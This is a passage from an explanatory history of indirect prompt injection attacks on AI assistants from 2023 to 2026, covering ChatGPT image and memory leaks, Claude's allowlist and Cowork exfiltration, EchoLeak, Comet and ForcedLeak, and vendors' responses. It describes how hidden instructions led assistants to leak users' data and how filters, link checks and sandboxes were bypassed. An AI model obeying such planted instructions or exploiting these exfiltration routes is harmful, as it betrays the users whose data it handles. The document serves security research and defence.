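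On 15 May, *Indirect Prompt Injection via YouTube Transcripts* (Willison, 2023) reported the first injection against a ChatGPT plugin that Willison had seen in the wild. Someone had added it to the end of a video's transcript, where it affected a plugin that summarized videos. Four days later, Willison's *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* linked to a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. In the demonstration, ChatGPT used the WebPilot plugin to read a web page with hidden instructions, fetched the latest email from Gmail through the Zapier plugin, and sent the result out by having WebPilot request another address. Rehberger published a screenshot but not the injected text. The demonstration came about eight weeks after OpenAI's announcement and five weeks after Willison's essay.

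OpenAI's own browser and code interpreter worked separately from the other plugins, so Willison had assumed in April that OpenAI was thinking about such attacks. Rehberger's attack instead used WebPilot, a plugin that also fetched web pages and that users could run alongside Zapier.

Willison recommended that assistants show users the full prompt and ask before they send anything. He did not think filters would be enough, because a persistent attacker would find whatever they missed. He knew confirmation had gaps too, because a user may click a link without realizing what its address contains. A related leak, through images in ChatGPT's replies, became public the same day, but OpenAI did not begin to mitigate it until December.

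### Early discovery and slow uptake

These dates make it hard to argue that experts failed to discover the risk. OpenAI's testers found prompt injection before plugins launched, and outside researchers described the indirect kind within weeks of Bing Chat's announcement. *Not what you've signed up for* dates its mock application to before Bing Chat's launch, though the paper's first version already discusses the product's behaviour. Even these researchers underestimated how quickly products would change. Abdelnabi recalled that an assistant that reads and sends email had seemed "a bit futuristic" when they wrote the paper, but companies were offering such assistants within weeks.

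The news also reached other specialists quickly. On 7 March Schneier (2023) recommended the paper to readers of his security blog as a good survey, in a post titled *Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*. Most of the comments were about whether language models understand language or make things up, though one reader explained to another that the hidden instructions arrive in search results. Blog comments are weak evidence about a profession, but these show how easily people could read about a new way to attack a product and discuss the model instead.

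Better evidence comes from David C of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), who wrote in December 2025 that many security professionals with web experience still misunderstood prompt injection because they assumed it was like SQL injection. This is one person's impression, though his work involves talking to such people. The comparison may lead an engineer to expect a complete fix, as parameterised queries are for SQL injection, and to treat the risk as temporary. An earlier NCSC warning may have encouraged the comparison, at least as the press presented it. A security company's blog reported the warning under the headline *Prompt injection could be the SQL injection of the future, warns NCSC*.

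OpenAI's case is less clear. It named the risk and started with a small group of users, so it may have understood the danger and decided to accept some of it. The announcement suggests a narrower failure, in which OpenAI recognized prompt injection in general but did not publicly work through what its plugins could do together. Of the three delays, the delay to recognition was zero for the general risk but may have been longer for particular combinations of plugins.

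### Whether developers can eliminate indirect injection

In April 2023, Willison held that no protection was fully reliable, and the official view is now close to his. David C calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he argues that they can only reduce the risk in a language model, so it may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He recommends a rule from an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant reading a stranger's email would lose access to any tool the stranger could not use.

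Two weeks after that post, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) said that prompt injection, like scams, was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* objected to the comparison. People can learn to recognize a scam, but only the developer can fix a flaw in the product, so the comparison seems to shift responsibility to users.

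The comparison is more useful in OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026). A company that employs customer service staff expects some customers to deceive them, so it limits the refunds each employee can give. OpenAI wants similar limits on AI agents, so that a successful deception does little damage. It reports that newer models are better at resisting blunt commands in a web page, and that attackers have turned to plausible business emails. A filter for these emails has to detect a lie, often without the necessary context.

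Government agencies draw a stricter conclusion. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate, the NCSC and four other agencies, says organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. That seems to exclude managing an ordinary mailbox, one of the main things people want an assistant for. The guidance names web search as a route for indirect injection and warns that every added component gives attackers another opening. In June 2026 Ariel Fogel of OWASP still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

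Developers can still rule out some consequences. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes CaMeL, a design that turns the user's request into a program in a restricted language. A separate interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces security rules. Text from a web page then cannot silently change which commands run, even if the model would have obeyed it. The page could still give the model false information to summarize, so the guarantee covers the system's actions but not the truth of its answers.

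Some companies that sell agents now acknowledge that part of the risk will remain. Mick McNeil, the head of Deliverance AI, which sells an agent platform, said in December 2026 that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection" (Constantin, 2026, *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail*). His statement agrees with the NCSC's position, but it also suits a vendor whose customers would otherwise hold it responsible.

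## 2023 to 2024: replies that load images and memory that persists

OpenAI restricted the network access of its code interpreter and browsing plugin in March 2023, but data could already leave ChatGPT through the images in its replies.

### How displaying a picture sends data

ChatGPT writes its replies in Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. Asterisks around a word make it bold, and a web address inside a certain pattern of brackets stands for a picture. The client, which is the web page or app where the user reads the reply, converts this notation into a formatted page. The reply contains only the picture's address, so the client must request the file from the server there.

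An attacker therefore only has to get the model to write an address with private text at the end. The user's browser sends the request, so cutting off the model's network access would not stop it, and it would not pass through a firewall around OpenAI's servers.

An image in an email reveals less than an image in a language model's reply, because the email's sender writes the image's web address in advance. A model can write a new address for every reply and include part of the conversation in it.

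Roman Samoilenko, a software engineer, demonstrated the attack on the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI released on 14 March 2023. *New prompt injection attack on ChatGPT web version* describes a website that secretly adds instructions to any text a visitor copies from it. When the visitor pastes the text into ChatGPT, it ends each answer with a transparent picture one pixel wide. The pictures' addresses sent the user's questions to Samoilenko's server one after another in one test, and code that ChatGPT had just corrected in another. Willison (2023) linked to the demonstration on 14 April and called it ingenious.

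### Eight months to a partial fix

Johann Rehberger, who later demonstrated the email theft through plugins, found the image flaw independently that spring, according to SecurityWeek's *Malicious GPT Can Phish Credentials, Exfiltrate Them to External Server*. He found it in two products and reported it to Microsoft on 8 April and to OpenAI on 9 April.

Microsoft acknowledged the problem in Bing Chat and told Rehberger on 15 June that it had fixed it. *Bing Chat*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, attributes the fix at least partly to a Content Security Policy, which is a website's list of the servers from which the browser may load material for a page. Microsoft's list allowed images from four of its own addresses. An attacker could still get the model to write any address, but the browser would not contact a server that wasn't on the list.

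OpenAI triaged the report as "won't fix", according to Embrace The Red's *Advanced Data Exfiltration Techniques with ChatGPT*. It then added features that made the flaw more useful to an attacker, including custom instructions, a text that the user writes once and ChatGPT receives with every message. Months before ChatGPT had a memory, Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* showed that an attacker who got a line into that text could make the leak permanent. In September, Rehberger combined pictures with plugins. A long conversation is awkward to send in a picture's address, so he had ChatGPT use a plugin to save the conversation as a document or even a video, and used the picture only to send himself the link. He gave OpenAI a draft of his findings on 23 September and received an automated reply.

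Rehberger argued that a fix in April would have been simple and inexpensive, and that fixing the problem was getting harder as more plugins came to rely on showing images from their own servers. He could judge OpenAI's engineering only from outside, but Microsoft's fix took less than ten weeks, which supports his claim about an early fix. Bing Chat, however, needed images from far fewer places.

In December, Rehberger stole a consenting volunteer's conversation in a live demonstration. The next day, the same kind of picture no longer loaded in his browser. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that the web client now checked with an OpenAI server that a picture's address was safe before displaying it. OpenAI did not publish the criteria. Nine of 36 nearly identical test addresses on Rehberger's own server still passed, and he could not work out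 why.

The check also ran only if the client requested it, which the web client did but the iPhone app did not, so the app still loaded images unchecked. Rehberger warned that OpenAI would have to repeat the fix in each client, and suggested doing the check on the server to cover every client. On 21 December, Willison (2023) linked to Rehberger's post, called the solution "half-baked" and expected that a creative attacker would get past it.

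The warning about clients proved correct within months. ChatGPT's macOS and Android apps shipped in 2024 without the check, as Rehberger recounts in Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. OpenAI already knew of the danger and had written a partial fix, but the fix was built into one client, and nothing in the design carried it over to the next.

### The case for "won't fix"

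Much of the best defence of OpenAI's original decision comes from Samoilenko's account of the attack. He wrote that it "doesn't take advantage of any vulnerabilities" but combines a set of tricks. It needed a user who pasted text without reading it. ChatGPT's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so the instructions sometimes failed. Passwords and access keys were very difficult to extract, and a slow reply could give the attack away. He accepted that users are responsible for checking what they paste, but thought OpenAI should stop ChatGPT from replying with pictures.

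In early April 2023 few users had plugins, so for most people a stranger's text could reach ChatGPT only if they pasted it in, and an attacker could obtain at most one conversation. ChatGPT displayed images by design, and the known attacks were demonstrations.

OpenAI's general policy on such reports was reasonable too. On 11 April, two days after Rehberger's report, OpenAI (2023) announced a bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. It excluded problems with what the model says. TechTarget's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program with Bugcrowd* quotes OpenAI's explanation that these are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed" and often need substantial research. This is true of prompt injection, which no company has fully fixed since. If OpenAI's staff saw Rehberger's report as one more way to make the model misbehave, it made sense to leave it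 to the people who train models.

However, the report described two problems. The model followed instructions in a stranger's text, and the client contacted any server named in the model's output. The second was a separate bug in ordinary software, which Microsoft fixed with a short list of allowed addresses, although its model remained as open to injection as before. OpenAI's rules made an exception for model behaviour with a "directly verifiable security impact", and an entry in a stranger's server log containing the user's words seems to meet that condition. The rules came out after the report, so they may not have governed the decision, but they show that the company could already draw the right distinction.

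The defence also depends on users continuing to paste text into ChatGPT themselves. The month before, OpenAI had announced plugins, including a browser that would load strangers' web pages without any pasting. "Won't fix" was a tolerable answer for the product most people were using in April, but a poor one for the product OpenAI was building.

### Memory that a web page can write

On 13 February 2024, OpenAI began testing memory with a small share of its users. In an example from OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), a user mentions a toddler who loves jellyfish. When the user later asks for a birthday card, ChatGPT suggests a jellyfish in a party hat. Users could tell ChatGPT what to remember or let it pick up details by itself. Deleting a conversation did not delete the memories that came from it.

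The model selects what to remember and calls a tool that saves it as a line of text in the user's account. In its announcement, OpenAI promised to reduce bias and to steer ChatGPT away from storing sensitive details, such as health information, unless the user asked. The announcement did not mention that someone other than the user might write to the memory.

OpenAI extended memory to ChatGPT Plus subscribers outside Europe and South Korea that spring, as VentureBeat reported. In May, Rehberger told the company that outsiders could plant memories. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* describes three ways to do this: a document in a connected Google Drive, an uploaded image, and a web page. Through the first two, ChatGPT stored an attacker's instructions as facts about the user, dozens at a time. An attacker could also make ChatGPT delete every stored memory.

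The web page did not work at first. Rehberger wondered whether OpenAI had hard-coded a rule that stopped ChatGPT from using its tools once it had read untrusted text. But reworded versions got through a few times, which such a rule would have prevented, so he concluded that the defence probably relied on a language model's judgment. He could not see why documents and images had no such defence.

OpenAI closed the report as a "Model Safety Issue", meaning it did not consider the problem a security vulnerability. (Anthropic initially closed a report about Claude on similar grounds in October 2025.) OpenAI's decision had some merit, since no data had left the product, ChatGPT displayed "Memory updated" when it stored something, and the user could inspect and delete the entry. A false memory mostly led to odd or biased answers, which language models also produce without an attacker.

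Rehberger replied that the attack damaged the integrity of the user's stored data, because it let someone change that data without permission. If a stranger could edit someone's address book by sending them an email, most engineers would call that a security flaw. ChatGPT's memory was also a record in a user's account, and differed mainly in that a language model edited it.

When OpenAI closed the memory report, it also treated it separately from the image report, although it had received both and had not yet fixed the image problem in the Mac app.

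In June Rehberger sent OpenAI a demonstration, which he called SpAIware, that combined the two problems. Hidden instructions on a web page made ChatGPT save a memory containing an instruction to end every later reply with an invisible image. The address of each image carried the user's message and ChatGPT's answer to the attacker. In July the hidden instructions stopped working, but Rehberger found another version that worked.

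OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September 2024, 17 months after the first report about pictures and about seven months after it began testing memory. The fix stopped the app from sending conversations out through pictures. Rehberger pointed out that web pages and documents could still write to memory, and he advised users to review their stored memories regularly. OpenAI had also extended memory to free users on 5 September, so many more people now had a memory that a stranger could edit. The fix would protect their conversations only as long as the link check caught every dangerous address.

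Readers could easily mistake where the flaw lay. The image can be harmless, since the request for it carries the data out. But Schneier (2024), in *Hacking ChatGPT by Planting False Memories into Its Data*, summarized the attack as starting from a link to "a malicious image", and one reader proposed starting with a fix for malicious images. The planted text stayed in one user's account, but another reader thought the attack might have altered a global memory shared by all users.

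### Tenable's findings

Rehberger reported several ways around the link check in October 2024, and the security company Tenable reported another on 10 December. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* explains that the check always approved addresses on a well-known site that forwards visitors to other sites, so an approved address could lead to an attacker's server. Tenable asked for updates six times by 4 March 2025 and published its advisory with the flaw still open.

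Tenable's second report, *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT*, came later in December and concerned memory. By then, OpenAI was using a separate model, SearchGPT, to read web pages, and SearchGPT could not see the user's memories or earlier messages. This separation was sensible, because hidden instructions in a page would reach a model with nothing private to reveal. But ChatGPT reads SearchGPT's answer as part of the conversation. The report shows that a comment under a blog post could make SearchGPT write new instructions in its answer, which ChatGPT then followed with full access to the user's memories. OpenAI had not treated SearchGPT's output as untrusted.

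Tenable had trouble delivering this report. On 30 December OpenAI's support staff repeatedly referred Tenable to the bug bounty platform, which Tenable said it could not use, and said this was the only way to get help. The same day another member of staff wrote that Tenable had the right address. This may have been ordinary confusion over the holidays. Tenable rated both flaws as medium in severity, so the delay did not involve anything it considered an emergency.

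OpenAI responded faster to a third report, about links that open ChatGPT with a question already filled in and submitted. According to Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025), the company began rolling out a fix on 22 April 2025, a week after the report. Tenable found in May that the problem persisted. OpenAI asked for suggestions, and on 11 July it said it had improved the link check and added protection against automatic submission.

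The data within an attacker's reach grew on 10 April 2025, when OpenAI let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations as well as on saved memories. Rehberger then rechecked the bypasses he had reported the previous October and found some still open. Embrace The Red's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection* shows a malicious PDF sending out the record of recent conversations. This attack also reached what the user had typed before it began, which SpAIware could not do. Rehberger asked OpenAI several times about the status of the flaw and published after getting no answer.

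In November, Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) collected the company's findings into seven vulnerabilities and techniques. One worked without the user visiting a site or pasting anything. Tenable built a website about an obscure topic and showed instructions only to OpenAI's browsing system, so the site looked normal to search engines. When someone asked ChatGPT about the topic, it found the site and read the instructions. Another technique used a flaw in how ChatGPT's website formatted text to hide instructions in a reply, so even a careful reader would miss them. The instructions stayed in the conversation, and ChatGPT read them on the next turn.

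Tenable combined these techniques into four complete attacks. It did most of the research on GPT-4o, an older model, and showed that three of the attacks also worked with GPT-5. It demonstrated the fourth, a memory that leaks every later conversation, only with GPT-4o. OpenAI had fixed some of the flaws by then. Tenable reported no success rates, so the demonstrations show that these routes existed but give little indication of how often an attacker would succeed.

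### The link check since 2026

On 16 December 2025 OpenAI fixed a further group of flaws, which the security company Radware had reported in September. According to SecurityWeek, the flaws let instructions hidden in emails and shared files control ChatGPT. Six weeks later OpenAI publicly explained the whole class of attack in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026). It says a list of trusted sites is not enough, because a trusted site may forward the request elsewhere. Strict lists also produce so many warnings that users learn to click through them.

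The new check is based on whether OpenAI's crawler has already found the exact address, rather than on whether the site is trustworthy. The crawler explores the public web without access to anyone's conversations, and OpenAI keeps an index of the addresses it finds. ChatGPT may load an address automatically if that exact address is in the index. An address with a user's words added to it almost certainly isn't, so ChatGPT must try something else or show the user a warning. OpenAI says only that an indexed address is much less likely to contain private data. It notes that the check does nothing about false or harmful content on the page.

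In March 2026, OpenAI described its approach as source-sink analysis, which is an older method from software security. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, and a sink is an ability that becomes dangerous under that influence, such as loading a web address. Applying this method to the Mac app in May 2024 would have put the writable memory and the picture loading in the same analysis. OpenAI now applies its check to page visits in its Atlas browser and in Deep Research, its tool for long research tasks.

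Later that month OpenAI (2026) opened a second bounty programme for risks that do not count as security vulnerabilities. It accepts reports of attacks in which a stranger's text makes an agent leak a user's data, and the safety and security teams can pass reports to each other. These rules would probably have covered Rehberger's memory report. But the attack must work at least half the time, so one as erratic as Samoilenko's might not qualify.

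In May 2026, the security company Permiso found that ChatGPT still loaded pictures from pages it had summarized (The Hacker News, 2026). Loading them revealed the reader's IP address and browser type to the page's owner, much as pictures in email do. OpenAI's check is not designed to prevent this, because the picture's URL need not contain anything private. Permiso also got ChatGPT to display fake security alerts and QR codes.

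In June OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode, an optional setting that restricts outgoing requests for users who are especially worried about leaks. By then ChatGPT could also display small working web pages inside a conversation. OpenAI ran these pages in a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep their code away from the user's account and the network, but the company Parameter Labs found a way out. *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts* (Willison, 2026) describes how anyone who opened a shared conversation and clicked the preview could lose control of their account, and how the private data again left through an image's address. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison thought rather low.

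Researchers at Check Point, another security company, used a different flaw in the same preview feature to bypass Lockdown Mode. In the desktop app, stealing chats required no click from the user, according to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026). OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September, about three months after launching the mode. For some users, the conversation such an attack could expose now includes much more than what they typed. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources memory can draw on.

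## 2025 to 2026: assistants that run code, use accounts and browse while logged in

OpenAI had cut ChatGPT's first code interpreter off from the internet, which was safe but inconvenient because programs often depend on packages, ready-made code that programmers download from public collections. In September 2025 Anthropic tried a compromise by giving its Claude models a private computing environment where they could run programs and create files. The environment could connect only to internet addresses on an allowlist. Briefly's *Anthropic's Claude convinced to exfiltrate private data* reports that network access was on by default for Pro and Max subscribers and off by default for teams.

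### Anthropic's own address on the allowlist

Anthropic called the default setting "Package managers only" and wrote that it balanced functionality with security. Johann Rehberger, who had reported the image and memory flaws in ChatGPT, looked up the approved addresses. The short list began with Anthropic's own API, which customers' programs use to send requests to Claude.

Every customer sends requests and uploads files to the same API address, and a secret key in each request identifies the account. In Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate*, Rehberger explains that if an attacker's document got Claude to upload a file with the attacker's key, the file would go to the attacker's account, even though Claude had contacted only an approved address. One upload could hold 30 megabytes, far more than an attacker could fit into the address of an invisible image.

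In Rehberger's demonstration, the user asked Claude to summarize a malicious document. Claude used a new feature for searching past chats to retrieve the user's latest conversation, then uploaded it to the attacker. This worked on the first attempt, but Claude then refused for a while, apparently because the key looked suspicious, until Rehberger reworked the instructions. The model's training made the attack harder, but the network settings did not block it.

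Rehberger reported the problem to Anthropic on 25 October 2025 through HackerOne, a platform that handles vulnerability reports for many companies. An hour later he received a reply closing the report as out of scope on the grounds that the problem was a model safety issue. OpenAI had given the same reason for closing his memory report in 2024. On 30 October Anthropic told him that leaks of this kind were in scope and blamed the closure on a "process hiccup". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration*, he heard this after publishing his findings.

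The first reply was partly right, because Claude had obeyed a stranger's instructions. But as with ChatGPT's images, the report also described an ordinary software fault that engineers could fix. Rehberger distinguished between safety, which protects against accidents, and security, which protects against adversaries.

By October, Anthropic had also warned users in its documentation that someone could trick Claude into sending conversations, project files and data from connected services to malicious third parties. It advised them to monitor Claude and stop it if it accessed data unexpectedly. Anthropic therefore knew about the general risk, but it did not say in the warning that the default setting left this route open. Rehberger expected people to assume that "Package managers only" was secure. To fix the problem, he suggested letting the environment communicate only with the logged-in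 user's account.

### The same route in Claude Cowork

Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work, on 12 January 2026, eleven weeks after Rehberger's report. Cowork runs on the user's computer, reads and changes files in a folder the user selects, and executes code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer isolated from the real one's other programs. The virtual machine blocked access to most of the internet but allowed access to Anthropic's API.

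Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that the route still worked. PromptArmor, a security company, hid instructions in a document that looked like a "skill", a file that teaches Claude how to do a task and that people often share online. When the user asked Cowork to analyse a folder of property records, Claude uploaded a loan estimate with partial Social Security numbers to the attacker's account, without anyone having to approve it. PromptArmor used Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but the route also worked with the stronger Opus 4.5 in a separate test.

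Willison (2026) linked to the demonstration and called it "a creative workaround", but Rehberger had published the workaround the previous October. Cowork mainly changed what an attacker could steal and from whom. Rehberger had taken a conversation from a chat product, whereas Cowork gave Claude access to a folder of working documents and was meant for people who do not program.

Anthropic again published warnings at launch. It described Cowork as a research preview with "unique risks due to its agentic nature and internet access", and advised users to keep sensitive files out of Cowork's reach and watch for suspicious actions that might indicate prompt injection. PromptArmor objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to let Cowork organise their desktops, where many people keep such files. It quoted Willison's view that it was unfair to expect "regular non-programmer users" to recognise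 suspicious actions. By 16 January, Anthropic had acknowledged the risk and was updating the virtual machine, according to TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection*.

Anthropic had built Cowork in a week and a half, using its programming tool Claude Code to write all of the code. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* raises the question of whether security got enough attention in that time. Haste may be part of the explanation, but the engineers had put considerable work into isolating Claude. The virtual machine had its own operating system and could access only the folder the user had chosen, and the user's passwords stayed outside it. However, the engineers had not closed a known way out of the virtual machine.

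Some customers may have understood Claude Cowork less accurately than Anthropic did. Borah (2026), in *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, writes that most security teams evaluate Cowork "as if it were a chatbot with extra buttons", although it runs commands on an employee's computer and browses with that person's logins. This is one writer's generalisation on the blog of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. If it is right, security teams still commonly thought of the product as a bare model in July 2026.

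### A destination filter or a capability grant

Companies seldom explain how their threat models went wrong, but Anthropic did in May 2026, in *How we contain Claude across products*. Its engineers had thought of the allowlist as "a destination filter" that set which domains Claude could contact. They now think it is better to see it as "a capability grant", because allowing a domain also allows every function that a program can reach through it. Approving Anthropic's API so that Cowork could work had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic writes that the sandbox "worked perfectly", but data was still exfiltrated because the program that checked outgoing traffic let a file through to an approved address.

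Suppose a company allows parcels to leave its warehouse only if they are addressed to one office building. If anyone can rent a mailbox in that building, the rule won't prevent theft, because a guard who correctly checks every street address will still let the stolen goods through.

A reviewer who thinks of the list as a filter asks whether Anthropic's servers are trustworthy, and they are, while one who thinks of it as a grant asks what a hostile customer of Anthropic could do there. The second question takes much more work to answer because the reviewer has to examine every service on the list. Some of the approved addresses belonged to public collections of code, and Rehberger suspected that other entries might allow similar attacks. A service can also add a function later, which would change what the list permits even if nobody edits it.

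Anthropic fixed the problem by adding another checking program inside the virtual machine. It intercepts traffic to the API and allows only requests with the machine's own temporary credential, so a request with an attacker's key fails. Anthropic could not easily do this check on its servers, where a request from Cowork looks like one from any other customer's program. The fix closely resembles what Rehberger had recommended for the chat product in October, but Anthropic presents the incident as a discovery about Cowork and does not mention the earlier report.

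It also gives no date for the repair. The route still worked in mid-January, so it went unrepaired for at least four months after Claude's code environment launched. By 30 October, less than two months after the launch, Anthropic had accepted that the risk was real, but it did not repair the route before the next product came out.

Anthropic also blames homemade software, since its own traffic checker failed while the virtual machine and other widely used components held. This seems mistaken, because the checker enforced the list it was given, and a better-tested program with the same list would have allowed the same upload.

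### Other risks that Anthropic missed

The same post describes three other mistakes. In one, Claude Code trusted the contents of a folder too early. Claude Code runs on a programmer's computer and, before starting work in a folder, asks whether the user trusts it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three ways for a malicious project to run code before the user had answered. Claude Code read the project's settings as it started up, and an attacker could have written those settings, since programmers often download other people's projects to inspect them. Anthropic changed Claude Code to read the settings after the user agrees.

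Another mistake was to overlook the user as a route for an attack. In an internal Anthropic exercise in February 2026, a researcher emailed an employee a prompt that looked like a routine request from a colleague, and the employee pasted it into Claude Code. The prompt included an instruction to send secret login credentials to an outside server, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences rely on distinguishing the user's instructions from a stranger's, but here the user had entered the stranger's instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on access to files and the network would have stopped the theft.

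After the exercise, staff shared the working prompt in Slack, the company's internal chat. Someone then pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read Slack, so the team added a marker to the discussion to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

Many companies install software on employees' computers to look for signs of a break-in. The virtual machine that confined Claude also kept this software out, so corporate security teams could not see what Claude was doing. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve records afterwards, but admits this is not the same as live monitoring.

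Anthropic had also relied on users to approve Claude Code's actions, and found that they accepted about 93% of requests. Some of those approvals were surely correct, but Anthropic says people paid less attention as the requests piled up. It then confined the tool more tightly, which reduced requests by 84%. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, a separate product despite its name, approved certain emails and Teams messages automatically. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that an attacker could use these messages to steal files.

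Anthropic therefore concludes that how strongly a product is isolated should depend on whether its users can judge what the agent is about to do. A programmer may recognise a dangerous command, but Anthropic writes that it should not expect an office worker using Cowork to do so. Willison made a similar point in January, when he objected that Anthropic's warning asked office workers to spot suspicious actions.

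The company expects more problems from instructions that persist in memory and from systems in which one agent trusts another's output because it comes from "us". Tenable had already found that ChatGPT wrongly trusted SearchGPT's answers.

A similar mistake about trust came to light two months after the post. Claude for Chrome, an extension that lets Claude work in the browser, ran any of nine built-in tasks when it detected a click, without checking that a person had clicked. According to Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, the company Manifold Security showed that another extension could fake the click and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar, without planting any text for the model to read. This happened silently if the user had allowed Claude to act without asking.

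### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files and Teams chats. Only people inside an organisation can use it, but outsiders may still be able to attack it, because anyone can email an employee and Copilot may retrieve that email when the employee asks a question. The model then processes the outsider's text alongside confidential documents.

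*Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) describes how researchers at Aim Security exploited this. The attack was "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to click anything, only ask Copilot an ordinary question. Copilot then put confidential information into the address of an image, which the employee's browser requested.

Microsoft had anticipated prompt injection and had installed several defences:

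- A classifier looked for emails that contained instructions to an AI. The researchers wrote theirs as if it were addressed to the human recipient.
- Another filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
- A Content Security Policy, the same kind of allowlist that Microsoft had used to repair Bing Chat, stopped the browser from loading images from unapproved servers. One approved Microsoft service would fetch an outside address on request, so it passed the data on.

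In this last failure, Microsoft had approved a server without considering everything it could do for a stranger. Anthropic later described the same failure in its own product. Microsoft's list of approved addresses had also grown. Bing Chat's 2023 policy allowed images from four addresses, while the Copilot policy that Ravia reproduces has 29 different entries, several of which cover whole families of addresses.

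Aim reported the attack to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft tried to fix it in April, found related problems in May, and finished the fix before Aim published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft said the flaw had affected no customers. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, quotes Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, who considered five months for a fix "on the (very) high side". Gruss said Microsoft had called the finding "super groundbreaking", and that involving the right teams there and explaining the problem to them had taken time.

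Willison (2025) found EchoLeak less new, describing it as an extended variant of attacks that had already appeared in "a dozen different products". Microsoft had fixed the image leak in Bing Chat two years earlier, in less than ten weeks. Reddy and Gujral (2025) write in *EchoLeak* that people had largely considered such attacks theoretical until then. The data left in a familiar way, but the attack was new in that an outsider could start it with an email, without needing the victim to open a particular page or document.

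Reddy and Gujral recommend marking outside text to signal that the model should not follow instructions in it, although such labels do not guarantee that the model will ignore them. They also report that Microsoft added options to exclude outside messages from Copilot's input in some situations. This is a stronger measure because the model cannot follow instructions in an email it never receives, but it makes Copilot less useful to someone who wants a summary of their mail.

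### Comet and the logged-in browser

An assistant in a browser can reach more than one company's data because people stay logged in to many sites at once. In July 2025, Perplexity released Comet, a browser with an assistant that could read pages and act on them. In August, Brave, which makes a competing browser, described a flaw in Comet in *Agentic Browser Security*.

When a user asked Comet to summarize a page, it gave the model text from the page without separating it from the user's request. Brave planted instructions in a Reddit comment. Comet's assistant followed them, accessed the user's Perplexity account and Gmail, and gave the attacker enough information to take over the Perplexity account.

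Under browsers' same-origin policy, a script on one site generally cannot read the user's data on another, so a malicious page cannot simply open the visitor's mailbox. The user can visit both sites and copy text between them. Comet's assistant could do the same, but it followed instructions from a stranger. The policy worked as designed, but its designers had assumed that whoever moved between the sites would be acting for the user.

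Brave reported the flaw on 25 July, and Perplexity had a first fix within two days, which Brave found incomplete. The flaw seemed to be gone by 13 August, and Brave published its account a week later. Brave then added that further tests showed Perplexity had still not fully fixed the problem. Perplexity had also hired the firm Trail of Bits to audit Comet. Brave, which was building its own assistant, had a commercial interest in the subject. It recommended that browsers keep this kind of automated browsing separate from ordinary browsing and ask the user before any sensitive action.

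### Salesforce Agentforce and public forms

Companies use Salesforce's software to keep customer records, and its Agentforce product lets AI agents work with those records. Many of these companies have a website form where prospective customers can leave their details. The software copies each entry into the company's records, so an agent that reads only internal records may still be reading what a stranger typed.

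Noma Security exploited this in an attack it called ForcedLeak. It first tested whether a sales agent would handle unrelated requests by asking what colour red and yellow make, and the agent answered "Orange". Dataconomy's *Salesforce Agentforce hit by Noma ForcedLeak exploit* (2025) reports that Salesforce had restricted where data could go, but that its allowlist included an expired domain. Once an owner stops paying for a domain and it expires, someone else can usually register it. Salesforce had in effect assumed that a domain it once trusted would keep the same owner.

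Noma reported the ForcedLeak vulnerability in Agentforce to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. By 8 September Salesforce had stopped agents from sending output to untrusted addresses, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*. In April 2026 Capsule Security used public forms to extract data from both Agentforce and Microsoft's Copilot Studio, according to the OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026). Salesforce and Microsoft both issued patches.

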